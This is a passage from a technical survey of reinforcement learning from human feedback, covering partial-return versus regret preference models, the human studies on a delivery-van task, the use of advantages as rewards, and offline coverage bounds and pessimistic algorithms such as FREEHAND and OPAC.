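The partial-return model can fail in three settings.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is optimal if the win is 11, but the safe action is optimal if the win is 9. Annotators who always prefer the higher reward, without noise, rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so their labels can't be used to tell which action is better. Labels based on deterministic regret have the same problem here. With expected regret, the labels do differ between the two cases. When the risky action is optimal, the win and the loss both rank above the safe result because both come from the optimal decision.

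This failure can also occur when transitions are deterministic. Suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. If each step of the detour gives −4, the detour is better, and if each gives −6, the direct exit is better. But an annotator comparing one-step clips prefers any step of the detour to the direct exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build a counterexample like this for any fixed segment length.

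Noise can solve this problem, because how often people choose one option over another indicates how much better it is. But the learner then depends on annotators making mistakes at exactly the rate the logistic curve predicts, which Knox and colleagues call an undesirable crutch. Wang, Liu and Jin prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that comparisons may not determine the optimal policy if the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities is unknown, even with only two candidate curves. They prove the same for a hard threshold, which is the noiseless case.

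**Episodes of different lengths.** Under the partial return model, comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length. In the corridor, however, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 changes the task from reaching the goal to avoiding it, but leaves the labels the same. Noise in the labels does not help identify the constant. Under the regret model, the labels would change because different actions would be optimal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness of partial return may partly explain why researchers often give every episode a fixed length.

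When segments are one step long, as with the chatbot trained on single replies, partial return gives the same labels for every discount factor. Regret includes the value of what follows the action, so its labels still depend on the discount factor.

These results assume that the labels come from the model under study, so the proof that regret is identifiable does not cover annotators who judge by something else. Real datasets also never contain every pair of segments. To test the models with limited data, Knox and colleagues randomly generated 100 small deterministic grid worlds. For each preference model, they generated labels for pairs of segments and then learned a reward function from those labels using the same model. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without noise.

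### How people judged a delivery van

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either event ended the episode. Each step subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells also contained a coin that added 1 point or a roadblock that subtracted 1. The researchers described these rewards to the workers as dollars and let them drive the van before asking them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips.

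Of the 143 participants, 58 did badly on a test of how well they understood the task. Another 35 at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The researchers dropped both groups, which left 50 people and 1,812 labels. Since these people had learned the true rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and see which better predicted their choices.

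| Preference model | Average loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted them very well. Regret's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every recorded choice a probability of about 0.57, and partial return's loss is equivalent to a probability of about 0.54. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since an answer of "same" contributes at least 0.69 under either model. Knox and colleagues also deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree. This makes it easier to tell which model predicts better, but the gap could be smaller for randomly chosen clips.

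A separate analysis that did not rely on the exact formula for regret compared pairs with the same difference in partial return. People tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3. Where a clip started and ended therefore influenced their judgement independently of the rewards in it.

#### From the labels to a driving policy

Learning a reward function from regret is more complicated than predicting choices, because V* and Q* depend on the rewards that the learner is trying to find. In principle, the learner would have to solve the whole task again after every update. Knox and colleagues avoided this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of six features. They calculated in advance how much of each feature each policy in a collection would collect on average from every state. The value of each policy under any set of weights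 is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest of these values approximates V*. Their code used a smoothed maximum so that they could train the weights by gradient descent.

They then split the human labels into training sets of different sizes. With roughly 18 to 90 labels per set, the regret model produced near-optimal driving policies more often. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though those from the regret model usually had a slightly higher return.

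That comparison includes extra data collected to help the partial-return model. The first round of collection produced 1,437 of the 1,812 labels. When the researchers used only these, the partial-return model's policies were always worse than driving at random, while the regret model's were always near-optimal. In the second round, the researchers added pairs in which one clip reached the end of an episode early and the other did not. Such pairs help fix the constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined. The partial-return model can work well in this task, but it needs comparisons like these to do so.

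All the human labels come from one map with deterministic transitions. The two forms of regret are equal on such a map, so the study cannot show whether people credit a good decision or a lucky result. It also does not show how people judge a task whose rewards nobody has explained to them. Knox and colleagues add that learning with regret took more computation and was unstable, and that finding suitable policies and features could be difficult in complex domains.

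### Teaching people to follow a model

If people do not judge clips the way an algorithm assumes, one can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Everyone learned the same rewards, and the researchers influenced only how people used those rewards to compare clips, not what they valued.

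In their first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This was a proof of concept, since nobody can calculate these numbers in a real task with unknown rewards. In the next experiment, people learned to work out one of the two quantities themselves. They practised on other maps with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs without help. In a variation, people trained on the delivery task but gave their preferences in a spaceship game with its own rewards.

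The simplest intervention changed only the question. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgements by partial return, they instead asked, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage judgements by regret, they asked, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated this experiment on a map with tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Because luck mattered there, they tested the expected form of regret separately from the deterministic form, which they call the change in expected return (with the sign reversed).

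| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Labels closer to the target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, worse |
| Training, same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
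| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

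The last column is a judgement based on performance curves, which show how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies. In one case, where people learned to judge by partial return, their labels moved closer to that model but the learned rewards became worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of identifiability. Getting people to follow a model doesn't help if their labels then lack the information needed to learn the reward.

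Training people to use regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return. They rated the difficulty 2.4 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2. The researchers suspect that learning two tasks and a demanding calculation tired people. The control group's choices were already fairly close to the regret model, which also left less room for improvement.

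People seemed to find regret more sensible than partial return. In the original task, those trained to use regret rated their agreement with it at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for partial return. People also tended towards regret without any instruction, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future training could rely on this intuition instead of arithmetic.

The tunnel experiment came closest to testing whether people judge decisions or results, but its outcome is hard to interpret. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider the rewards and where the van ended up, but the answers moved significantly towards expected regret instead. The question about better decision-making had no significant effect. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence about how people treat luck, but it shows that a plausible wording can have an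 unintended effect.

The other results also come from small and selective samples. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly for failing checks of comprehension or attention. The significance tests count each labelled pair as a separate observation, although groups of nine or ten people produced the 450 to 500 pairs. If people differ in how they judge clips, the p-values overstate the evidence.

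Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also propose collecting both kinds of label. Annotators judging results would say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and those judging decisions would say that buying a ticket is a mistake, which can't be inferred from the first judgement or used to infer it. Researchers could ask both questions about the same recordings, provided annotators can keep the two questions separate.

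### Using the advantage as a reward

Most systems still model preferences by summed reward, whatever people actually judge by. In 2023 Knox and colleagues examined what happens when the labels follow regret but the learner assumes they follow partial return, the summed reward of a segment. The loss only fits a function g(s,a) whose sums over two segments predict the choice between them. If the labels follow regret, the best-fitting g is the optimal advantage A*. The learner then treats A* as a reward and uses reinforcement learning to maximize its sum.

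The exact A* preserves the optimal policies when it serves as a reward, as in the token-by-token version of DPO. Its maximum in every state is zero, so the highest total that any policy can collect is zero, and V is zero everywhere under this mistaken reward. It follows that

Q(s,a) = A*(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = A*(s,a).

Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is then optimal for the whole task, whatever the discount factor. In the corridor, a step towards the goal has a reward of 0 and a step away has a reward of −2, so even an agent that considers only immediate reward will walk to the goal.

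The mistake can even speed up the second stage. Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 100 grid worlds. The agents learned faster with either A* or an approximation of A* learned from 100,000 synthetic labels as the reward than with the true reward. This may help explain why standard RLHF works well even though partial return describes human preferences rather poorly. Much of the second stage is unnecessary in that case, because the best action already has the highest learned score.

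#### When an error creates a loop

A learned approximation of A* may not have a maximum of exactly zero in every state. Suppose every score in the corridor is 1.5 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal the error. An agent that picks the action with the highest score still walks to the goal. But if the scores are used as rewards, one step away and one step back earn a total of 1. The agent can repeat this loop forever, which without discounting earns more than reaching the goal.

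If the scores were only 0.5 too high, the same loop would total −1, and finishing would still be the best choice. Scores that are too low cause problems in tasks where the agent should keep going, such as balancing a pole, because the agent prefers to end the episode if every loop has a negative total.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic labels that followed regret. They compared policies that chose the highest learned score directly with policies that used the scores as rewards. The two kinds of policy performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which policy would do better. In the other two runs, both policies were near-optimal.

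A proposed remedy for a learner that still assumes partial return is to let segments continue after the episode ends, with zero reward for each additional step. If one segment reaches the goal after one step and another is still moving after three, a constant error in the score of each step now affects their totals differently, so the labels can help correct it. In 30 grid worlds, adding these steps brought the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, and greatly improved the policies trained with the scores as rewards.

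One could also subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, which makes the maximum zero. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it can change the optimal policies if the labels actually follow partial return. If the designer is confident that the labels follow regret, it is simpler to choose the action with the highest score and skip the second stage. Contrastive preference learning also skips that stage, but it fits a policy instead of scores.

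A true reward function is still useful if the transitions might change. An advantage depends on what happens after an action, so it is tied to the transitions under which people judged the clips. If the laboratory fits a stronger motor to its arm, a movement that used to lose the handle may become the best one. The old advantages would then be wrong, but a reward for opening the drawer would still be correct. Learning such a reward from regret-based labels takes more computation, because the procedure has to recalculate the values as the reward changes.

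### Preferences that no reward explains

Partial return and regret both give each segment a score, so neither can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three annotators compare a fast arm movement, a gentle one and a precise one. The first annotator ranks them in that order. The second prefers gentle, then precise, then fast, and the third prefers precise, then fast, then gentle. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer fast to gentle, two prefer gentle to precise, and two prefer precise to fast.

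A model that predicts the first two majorities correctly must score fast above gentle and gentle above precise, so it gets the third wrong. The best fit gives all three movements the same score and therefore predicts an even split on each comparison, although people split two to one. A single person's choices can also form a cycle, and Wang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence.

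Without a reward function, there is no expected return to maximize, so Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead. A policy is a von Neumann winner if its trajectories win, on average, at least half of an annotator's comparisons against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists if policies can be randomized. It is the equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each choose a policy and an annotator decides who wins.

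In the example, the von Neumann winner chooses each movement a third of the time. If the majorities differ in size, the proportions differ too. Suppose people prefer fast to gentle in 60% of comparisons, gentle to precise in 70%, and precise to fast in 80%. The winner then chooses fast with probability 1/3, gentle with probability 1/2 and precise with probability 1/6. Any policy that always makes the same movement would win exactly half its comparisons against this mixture.

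Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences, have long called this solution maximal lotteries. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only one that satisfies two consistency conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same lottery, they also arrive at it when combined. The second is, roughly, that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the other options' chances.

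If preferences follow summed reward and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy. With random transitions it may not be, because a policy can win most comparisons without having the highest average return. In the example of the safe action and the gamble, the gamble wins 66% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner always gambles. The von Neumann winner handles cyclic preferences, but it does not correct for luck if annotators judge by results.

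To find a von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues let two learners act in separate copies of the same environment. If preferences depend only on the final states, an annotator compares the two final states after each episode, and the learner with the preferred one receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Each learner's rewards change as its opponent improves, so it needs an algorithm designed for changing rewards. With finitely many states and actions, the number of episodes required grows at most as |S|²|A|H³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode and ε is the permitted error. Their algorithm for preferences over whole trajectories relies on further assumptions about the environment. Both algorithms must run new policies and obtain new comparisons throughout training, so a laboratory that has only a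 fixed set of recordings cannot use them.

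## What can be learned from a fixed dataset: coverage and sample size

A laboratory that has only recordings can judge a new controller only by what the recordings contain. They may include whole episodes like those the new controller would produce, or only the separate steps it would take, scattered over many episodes. The same task can require thousands of recordings or millions, depending on which the learner needs. Most of the theory deals with complete, undiscounted episodes of H steps and labels that depend on the total reward.

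### Covering steps and covering episodes

Let μ be the behaviour policy and π the target policy, which is the one the learner hopes to match. Write dπ_h(s,a) for the probability that π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. State–action coverage is the largest ratio of these probabilities to those in the data:

C_sa(π) = max over h, s and a of dπ_h(s,a) / dμ_h(s,a).

A value of 2 means that the recordings contain every state–action pair at least half as often as the target policy would produce it. Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for whole episodes τ:

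C_traj(π) = max over τ of dπ(τ) / dμ(τ).

Low values are good, and the ratio is infinite if the target policy does something that never occurs in the data. Both quantities are called concentrability coefficients.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two possible actions each, and the actions don't affect the next state. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 1/2, while the target policy always takes the first. At every step the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, so C_sa is 2. A whole episode of first actions has probability (1/2)²⁰ under the behaviour policy, so C_traj is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In 1,000 recordings, the target policy's action at each step appears about 500 times, but the chance that any recording contains all 20 is about 0.1%.

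State–action coverage is never worse than trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain why in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* The probability of a state–action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, and the ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between corresponding terms. But the two coverages can be equally bad. If any wrong action makes the arm lose the handle for good, the arm still holds it at step 20 and takes the right action there in only one of 2²⁰ recordings, so C_sa is also about a million. State–action coverage can be better only when different histories can lead to the same state. This can't happen in text generation, where the state includes all earlier tokens, so the last state–action pair identifies the whole text and the two coverages are always equal.

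### Why covering the steps can be enough

A single label for an episode does not show which step earned it, so one might expect the learner to need recordings of whole episodes like the target policy's. Jia and colleagues prove that it often does not. In their basic setting, each recording comes with its total reward, and the learner fits per-step rewards r̂ whose sums match these totals by least squares. With J(π) for the expected return of π and J(π; r̂) for its expected return under the fitted rewards, the error is at most of the order of

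H^(3/2) √( C_sa(π) log(|R|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of recordings, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Trajectory coverage does not appear.

The reason is easiest to see when r̂ gets the total of every possible recording exactly right, so that its errors at single steps add up to zero in each recording. If two recordings pass through the same state s at the same step, the end of the second could also have followed the beginning of the first, because a behaviour policy without memory acts the same way in s however it got there. The errors in this combined episode also add up to zero. The errors before s therefore have the same sum, c(s), on every route to s.

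The error in a step from s to s′ is therefore c(s′) − c(s). These differences cancel over any episode made up of recorded steps, much as the values of intermediate states cancel in token-level DPO. The fitted reward can therefore be wrong at every step and still give the right return for a policy that takes only recorded steps, even if the dataset contains none of its full episodes.

With a finite dataset the errors only nearly cancel. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a lemma that limits what is left. If g(s,a) is the error at each step, then

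( Eπ[Σ g] )² ≤ H · C_sa(π) · Eμ[ (Σ g)² ].

In the 20-step example, the squared average error on the target policy's episodes is at most 40 times the mean squared error on the recordings. A bound based on trajectory coverage would allow a factor of a million. Comparisons determine the total reward only up to an added constant, which doesn't change how policies rank when all episodes have the same length.

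### Two controllers that always tie

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that good state–action coverage does not guarantee that a learner can find a good policy from comparisons, even with unlimited data and a reward that is a sum of per-step rewards. This seems to be the opposite of the previous result.

Their construction is easy to apply to the robot arm. Opening the drawer takes two movements, each of which can be firm or gentle. Half the recordings show a firm movement and then a gentle one, and the other half show the reverse. The reward is either 1 for every firm movement and 0 for every gentle one, or the other way round. Every recording has a total of 1 in both cases, so either recording in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. The best policy makes two firm movements in the first case and two gentle ones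 in the second, for a return of 2. Any policy the learner chooses falls at least 1 short of that return in one of the two cases.

Each movement appears in half the recordings at each step, so C_sa is 2. C_traj is infinite because no recording contains two firm movements. With per-step rewards, a single recording would be enough to answer the question. Zhan and colleagues believe this is the first proof that offline learning from comparisons can be harder than ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

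The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the recordings. The analyses by both Jia and colleagues and by Ren and Xie assume a single behaviour policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. In the example, the second movement depends on the first, which the state does not include, so the beginning of one recording cannot be combined with the end of another. A memoryless policy with the same action frequencies would make two firm movements in a quarter of its recordings, and comparing these with the others would quickly reveal which movement earns the reward.

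Zhan and colleagues suggest that further assumptions, for instance about the structure of the reward, might make state–action coverage sufficient. Their example shows that assuming a summed reward is not enough. The recordings must also come from a suitable process, and a laboratory could easily violate this condition by accident. If one controller always moves firmly and then gently, and another does the reverse, pooling their recordings produces exactly this dataset. Adding the previous movement to the state would expose the problem, because no recording contains a firm movement after a firm one, so C_sa would be infinite too.

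### When every step has to succeed

The assumption that rewards are summed over steps also matters. Ren and Xie consider an all-success objective, in which each step earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the episode's reward is the product of the step rewards. They prove that any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H recordings, even with deterministic transitions and a C_sa of at most 2.

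A lock with 20 two-way switches shows the difficulty. Suppose the recordings contain random settings, and the label says only whether the lock opened. Nearly every label is a failure, and a setting with 19 correct switches gets the same label as one with none. Ren and Xie's lower bound on the expected loss is

¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)).

With 100,000 recordings of the lock, the loss can still be at least 0.20, where the best policy has a return of 1. Reducing the loss below 1/8 can take more than 262,000 recordings. If the label instead counted the correct switches, the reward would be a sum, and a few dozen recordings would be enough to work out all 20 settings.

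Giving a reward of 1 at the last step if nothing has failed would turn the all-success objective into a sum. The state would then have to record whether anything has failed. Random behaviour almost never reaches the last step without a failure, so C_sa would rise to about a million.

| Reward for an episode | Source of the recordings | Is a low C_sa enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over steps | One memoryless policy | Yes, under the theorems' other assumptions |
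| Sum over steps | Linked actions, for instance from pooled controllers | Not always, even with unlimited data |
| 1 only if every step succeeds | One memoryless policy | Not always: it may take about 2^H recordings |

Ren and Xie connect the all-success objective to mathematical reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil a solution. They also identify objectives between these extremes for which a number of recordings polynomial in H is enough. Whether that many is enough depends on how much information about the step rewards the episode's label retains, and how much remains when the learner computes values one step at a time.

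### Choosing the policy by its worst plausible value

A learner that maximizes its fitted reward may choose a bad policy even when the data cover a good one. Maximizing favours actions whose rewards are overestimated, and the largest overestimates tend to involve actions that are rare in the data. The basic method of Jia and colleagues fits one reward function and then optimizes it, so its guarantee requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. A pessimistic learner evaluates each policy using a low estimate of its value and needs good coverage of only one good policy.

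FREEHAND, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, applies pessimism to comparisons in three steps.

1. It finds the reward function under which the recorded preferences are most probable.
2. It keeps every reward function in its class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin ζ of the best. These form the confidence set.
3. It computes the lowest value that any reward function in the set gives to each policy, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

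Values here are relative to a reference distribution of episodes, such as the recordings themselves:

π̂ = argmax over π of min over r in the set of ( J(π; r) − E_ref[r(τ)] ).

The subtraction is necessary because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Suppose every reward function in the set rates a slow pull 0.4 to 0.8 above the average recording. A fast pull appears in only a few comparisons, so its rating ranges from −3 to 2, with a best estimate of 1. A learner that maximizes the best estimate pulls fast, whereas FREEHAND pulls slowly.

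The guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. Let v(π) be the true value of a policy relative to the reference and v_low(π) its lowest value in the set. If the set contains the true reward, then

v(π̂) ≥ v_low(π̂) ≥ v_low(π_target).

The chosen policy's value can therefore fall short of the target policy's by at most v(π_target) − v_low(π_target). This bound depends on how well the comparisons determine the target policy's value, and poor coverage of other policies does not increase it.

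For n comparisons, Zhan and colleagues bound the shortfall by

√( c · C_r² · κ² · log(N/δ) / n ),

where c is a constant and N measures the size of the reward class.

Their coverage coefficient, C_r, is based on a ratio computed for each wrong reward function in the class. The numerator is the function's error in the difference between the target policy's average reward and the reference's, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error on recorded pairs. C_r is the largest of these ratios, or zero if all are negative. When the recordings are the reference, C_r never exceeds √C_traj and can be far smaller. If all candidate rewards depend only on how the drawer moves, the recordings need to show enough different drawer movements, but not the target policy's exact motor commands. This is essential for a real arm, whose commands vary continuously and practically never repeat exactly.

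If the target is the reference, C_r is zero, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the average recording whenever the confidence set contains the true reward.

The other coefficient, κ, measures how flat the preference curve can get, and equals one divided by the curve's smallest slope over all possible reward differences. For the logistic curve, κ is about 5 if total rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 150 if they go up to 5, and about 22,000 if they go up to 10. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with κ². Zhan and colleagues point out that if total reward grows in proportion to H, this factor can grow exponentially with H.

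In the earlier example of the safe action and the gamble, annotators almost never chose a losing gamble, so the comparisons gave little information about the size of the loss. The factor κ accounts for the worst case of this kind. Learning from a dataset with many pairs of similar quality may take far fewer comparisons than the bound suggests.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that on some tasks with C_traj = C, any learner's error is at least on the order of the smaller of C − 1 and √((C − 1)/n). No learner can therefore avoid depending on trajectory coverage when rewards are general functions of whole episodes.

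### Planning with an uncertain model

The version of FREEHAND above requires known transition probabilities, which a laboratory with a real arm does not have. A second version, which uses model-based conservative planning, also estimates them from the recordings. It keeps every transition model that fits the recorded steps nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy with the highest value under the least favourable combination of reward and transitions. For example, if the recordings don't show whether a fast pull breaks the gripper, the method evaluates policies as if it could.

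Uncertainty about the transitions adds a second term to the bound:

H · r_max · √( c · C_P² · log(H·N_P/δ) / n ),

where r_max is the largest possible total reward, N_P measures the size of the class of transition models, and C_P measures how well the recordings cover the target policy's steps. The recordings do not need to cover whole episodes for this term, even if the reward depends on the whole episode. The learner can work out how the arm moves from steps scattered over many recordings. It still has to cover the reward differences, which the first term measures.

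Finding the exact worst case for every policy is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues therefore propose to replace the confidence set with a penalty. For known transitions, the objective becomes

max over π, min over r of J(π; r) − E_ref[r(τ)] − β Σ log P_r(label),

where the sum runs over the recorded comparisons. Gradient steps raise the objective for the policy and lower it for the reward function. The reward function tries to make the policy look bad, but it pays a price if it makes the recorded preferences improbable.

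This form suits neural networks, but gradient steps may not find the solution that the theorem assumes. The method must also sample episodes from the current policy, which in the offline setting would mean running that policy in a learned model. Zhan and colleagues cite good results from a similar relaxation in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, but report no experiments with preferences.

### OPAC: a pessimistic critic for episode labels

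Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), doesn't need an explicit transition model. The actor is the policy, and the critic f estimates the expected return after each action. In the basic setting, each recorded episode has one label Y, which can be noisy but on average equals the episode's total reward. OPAC starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability, then repeats two steps.

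1. **Evaluate.** Choose a critic f and a reward function r together, so that they minimize A + βB + βC for the current policy π_k.
2. **Improve.** Multiply the probability of each action by exp(f(s,a)/η), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A is the critic's estimate of how much better the current policy's actions are than the recorded ones, summed over the steps and averaged over the recordings. Keeping A small makes the critic pessimistic. B is the Bellman error, which measures how far f(s,a) is from r(s,a) plus the critic's value for the next state. Random transitions would inflate this error, so OPAC subtracts the smallest error that any critic in its class achieves on the same targets. C is the squared difference between the label and the sum of the estimated rewards.

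The evaluation step thus searches for the least favourable assessment of the policy that fits the labels and recorded transitions. After K rounds, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random and follows it for the whole episode. Like the two-stage method, OPAC can separate luck from good decisions if the recorded states show the outcome.

#### The price of one label per episode

With step rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving aside logarithmic factors and errors of approximation, OPAC's shortfall from the best policy π* is at most of the order of

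H² √( C_sa(π*) / n ).

Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes about H⁴ C_sa(π*)/ε² recordings. Ren and Xie also prove that on some tasks no algorithm can achieve a shortfall smaller than order H²/√n, even when C_sa is at most 2 and transitions are deterministic. Each of these tasks is a chain with one state per step and two actions.

A rough calculation for such a chain gives the same rate. Suppose the two actions at each step differ slightly in reward, and the labels fluctuate by about H, as they would if annotators labeled each episode either 0 or H. From n recordings, the learner can estimate the difference at each step only to within about H/√n. If the true differences are no larger than that, the learner gets many of the H choices wrong and loses about H × H/√n in total.

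For learners that observe the reward at every step, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² recordings. If an episode has 20 steps and the permitted shortfall ε is 2, which is 10% of the largest possible return, then H³/ε² is 2,000 and H⁴/ε² is 40,000. The actual numbers also depend on constants, logarithms and coverage, but the extra factor of H is unavoidable in the worst case because the labels may be as noisy as their range allows. If the labels were exact totals, a learner could solve the chain with little more than one suitable recording per step.

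Ren and Xie's lower bound confirms only the dependence on H and n, because their hard tasks all have a C_sa of at most 2, although they describe their bounds as matching in every parameter, including coverage. The lower bound of Zhan and colleagues gives some support for the square-root dependence on C, since the two kinds of coverage are the same in a one-step task.

#### From scores to comparisons

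For pairwise preferences, Ren and Xie keep the algorithm and replace the squared error in C with the logistic loss of an ordinary reward model. The shortfall is then at most of the order of

√(1 + 1/α) · [ H² √(C_sa(π*)/n) + √(c′ · H · C_sa(π*)/n) ],

where α and c′ are constants that describe the preference model for total rewards between 0 and H. The leading term has the same form as before. This is an upper bound, and the matching lower bound applies to labels with scores, not to comparisons.

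The constants matter because the range of total rewards widens as episodes get longer. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed, but the slope of a logistic curve at a reward difference of H shrinks exponentially with H. With the usual scale and H = 20 steps, that slope is about 0.000000002. Any constant that depends on the smallest slope, as κ does, grows exponentially with H, so the H⁴ rate alone does not show how many comparisons long episodes require.

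Assuming that annotators' sensitivity is proportional to 1/H, where H is the episode length, would avoid the flat part of the curve. But annotators would then prefer a perfect episode to a worthless one only 73% of the time.

Comparing single actions is another way to avoid the problem. Zhan and colleagues analyse annotators who see one state and two possible actions and choose according to Q*. This is the regret model for one-step segments with a shared starting state. The learner fits the optimal advantage and picks the action with the highest estimate in each state. The flatness factor depends on the largest advantage instead of the total reward. An advantage can stay small even in a long task, for example when a wrong step adds only the time needed to correct it.

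The data must cover the states the optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, and each comparison needs an alternative drawn from all available actions. If the best action is always better than the others by a fixed margin, the required number of comparisons grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Annotators have to recognize optimal behaviour, as with regret in general.

### Assumptions that real datasets rarely meet

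All of these guarantees require realizability, meaning that the class of candidate reward functions contains the true one. A reward model whose inputs don't show whether the gripper is slipping fails this condition if slipping matters to the annotators, and more recordings will not correct the error. A larger class of reward functions makes the assumption more plausible but also loosens the bounds.

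OPAC also assumes Bellman completeness. For every critic in the class, every policy and every candidate reward, the function that adds the reward to the critic's expected next value must also be in the class. This can fail if, for example, all critics are linear in the distance between the gripper and the handle, and the gripper slips beyond a certain distance. The expected next value then drops suddenly at that distance, which no linear critic can represent. Adding a function with such a drop to the class may not help, since its own expected next values would have to be in the class as well. Ren and Xie allow small violations, but these add terms to the bound that do not shrink as the dataset grows, and poor coverage magnifies those terms.

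These theorems also require the right preference model, since they assume a known curve and, for OPAC, summed reward. The result can still hold if annotators judge complete episodes by expected regret, because A* can then serve as the reward. A policy's expected regret over an episode equals its shortfall from the best policy, an identity that Ren and Xie use in their proof, so a learner that maximizes the sum of A* minimizes that shortfall. However, the learner's reward class must contain A* after suitable shifting and scaling. This is harder to ensure than for a simple reward such as opening the drawer, because A* depends on everything that can happen next.

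Laboratories also tend to collect comparisons of short clips, whereas these theorems concern complete episodes. Laboratories cannot check the most important condition in advance, because C_sa(π*) depends on how often the best policy, which they do not know, would visit each state.

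## Why most methods collect fresh samples from the policy being trained

A laboratory that can run its robot arm again can record behaviour missing from its old recordings. Most RLHF methods run the current policy throughout training, for three reasons that people often conflate. First, policy-gradient estimates need samples from the current policy. Second, a learned reward is unreliable on behaviour missing from its training data. Third, new comparisons can correct errors that the old ones cannot reveal. The gradient estimates need new episodes but no new labels, whereas the corrections need someone to judge those episodes.

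### Gradients that fit only the current policy

Without discounting, the basic policy gradient is

∇J(π) = E_π[ Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · (G_t − b(s_t)) ],

where G_t is the return that followed step t and b is the baseline. The average runs over episodes that π itself produces. As an action becomes more probable it also appears in more of the samples, and the formula relies on this.

Suppose a firm pull earns 1, a gentle pull earns 0.5, and 10% of the old recordings show a firm pull. With fresh samples, gradient steps raise the probability of the firm pull towards 1. If the learner instead puts the old recordings into the same formula, with no baseline, it maximizes

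0.1 × 1 × log π(firm) + 0.9 × 0.5 × log π(gentle).

The firm pull then ends up with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. Gentle pulls are more likely because the recordings contain nine times as many of them, and this stays true however much the policy changes.

The same error would occur with a perfect reward function, so human feedback does not cause it. Methods that learn Q* can avoid it, because the equation for Q*(s,a) holds at every recorded step, no matter how the action was chosen.

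### Why reweighting old recordings is expensive

Importance weighting corrects the mismatch by multiplying each recording's contribution by

w(τ) = Π π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t),

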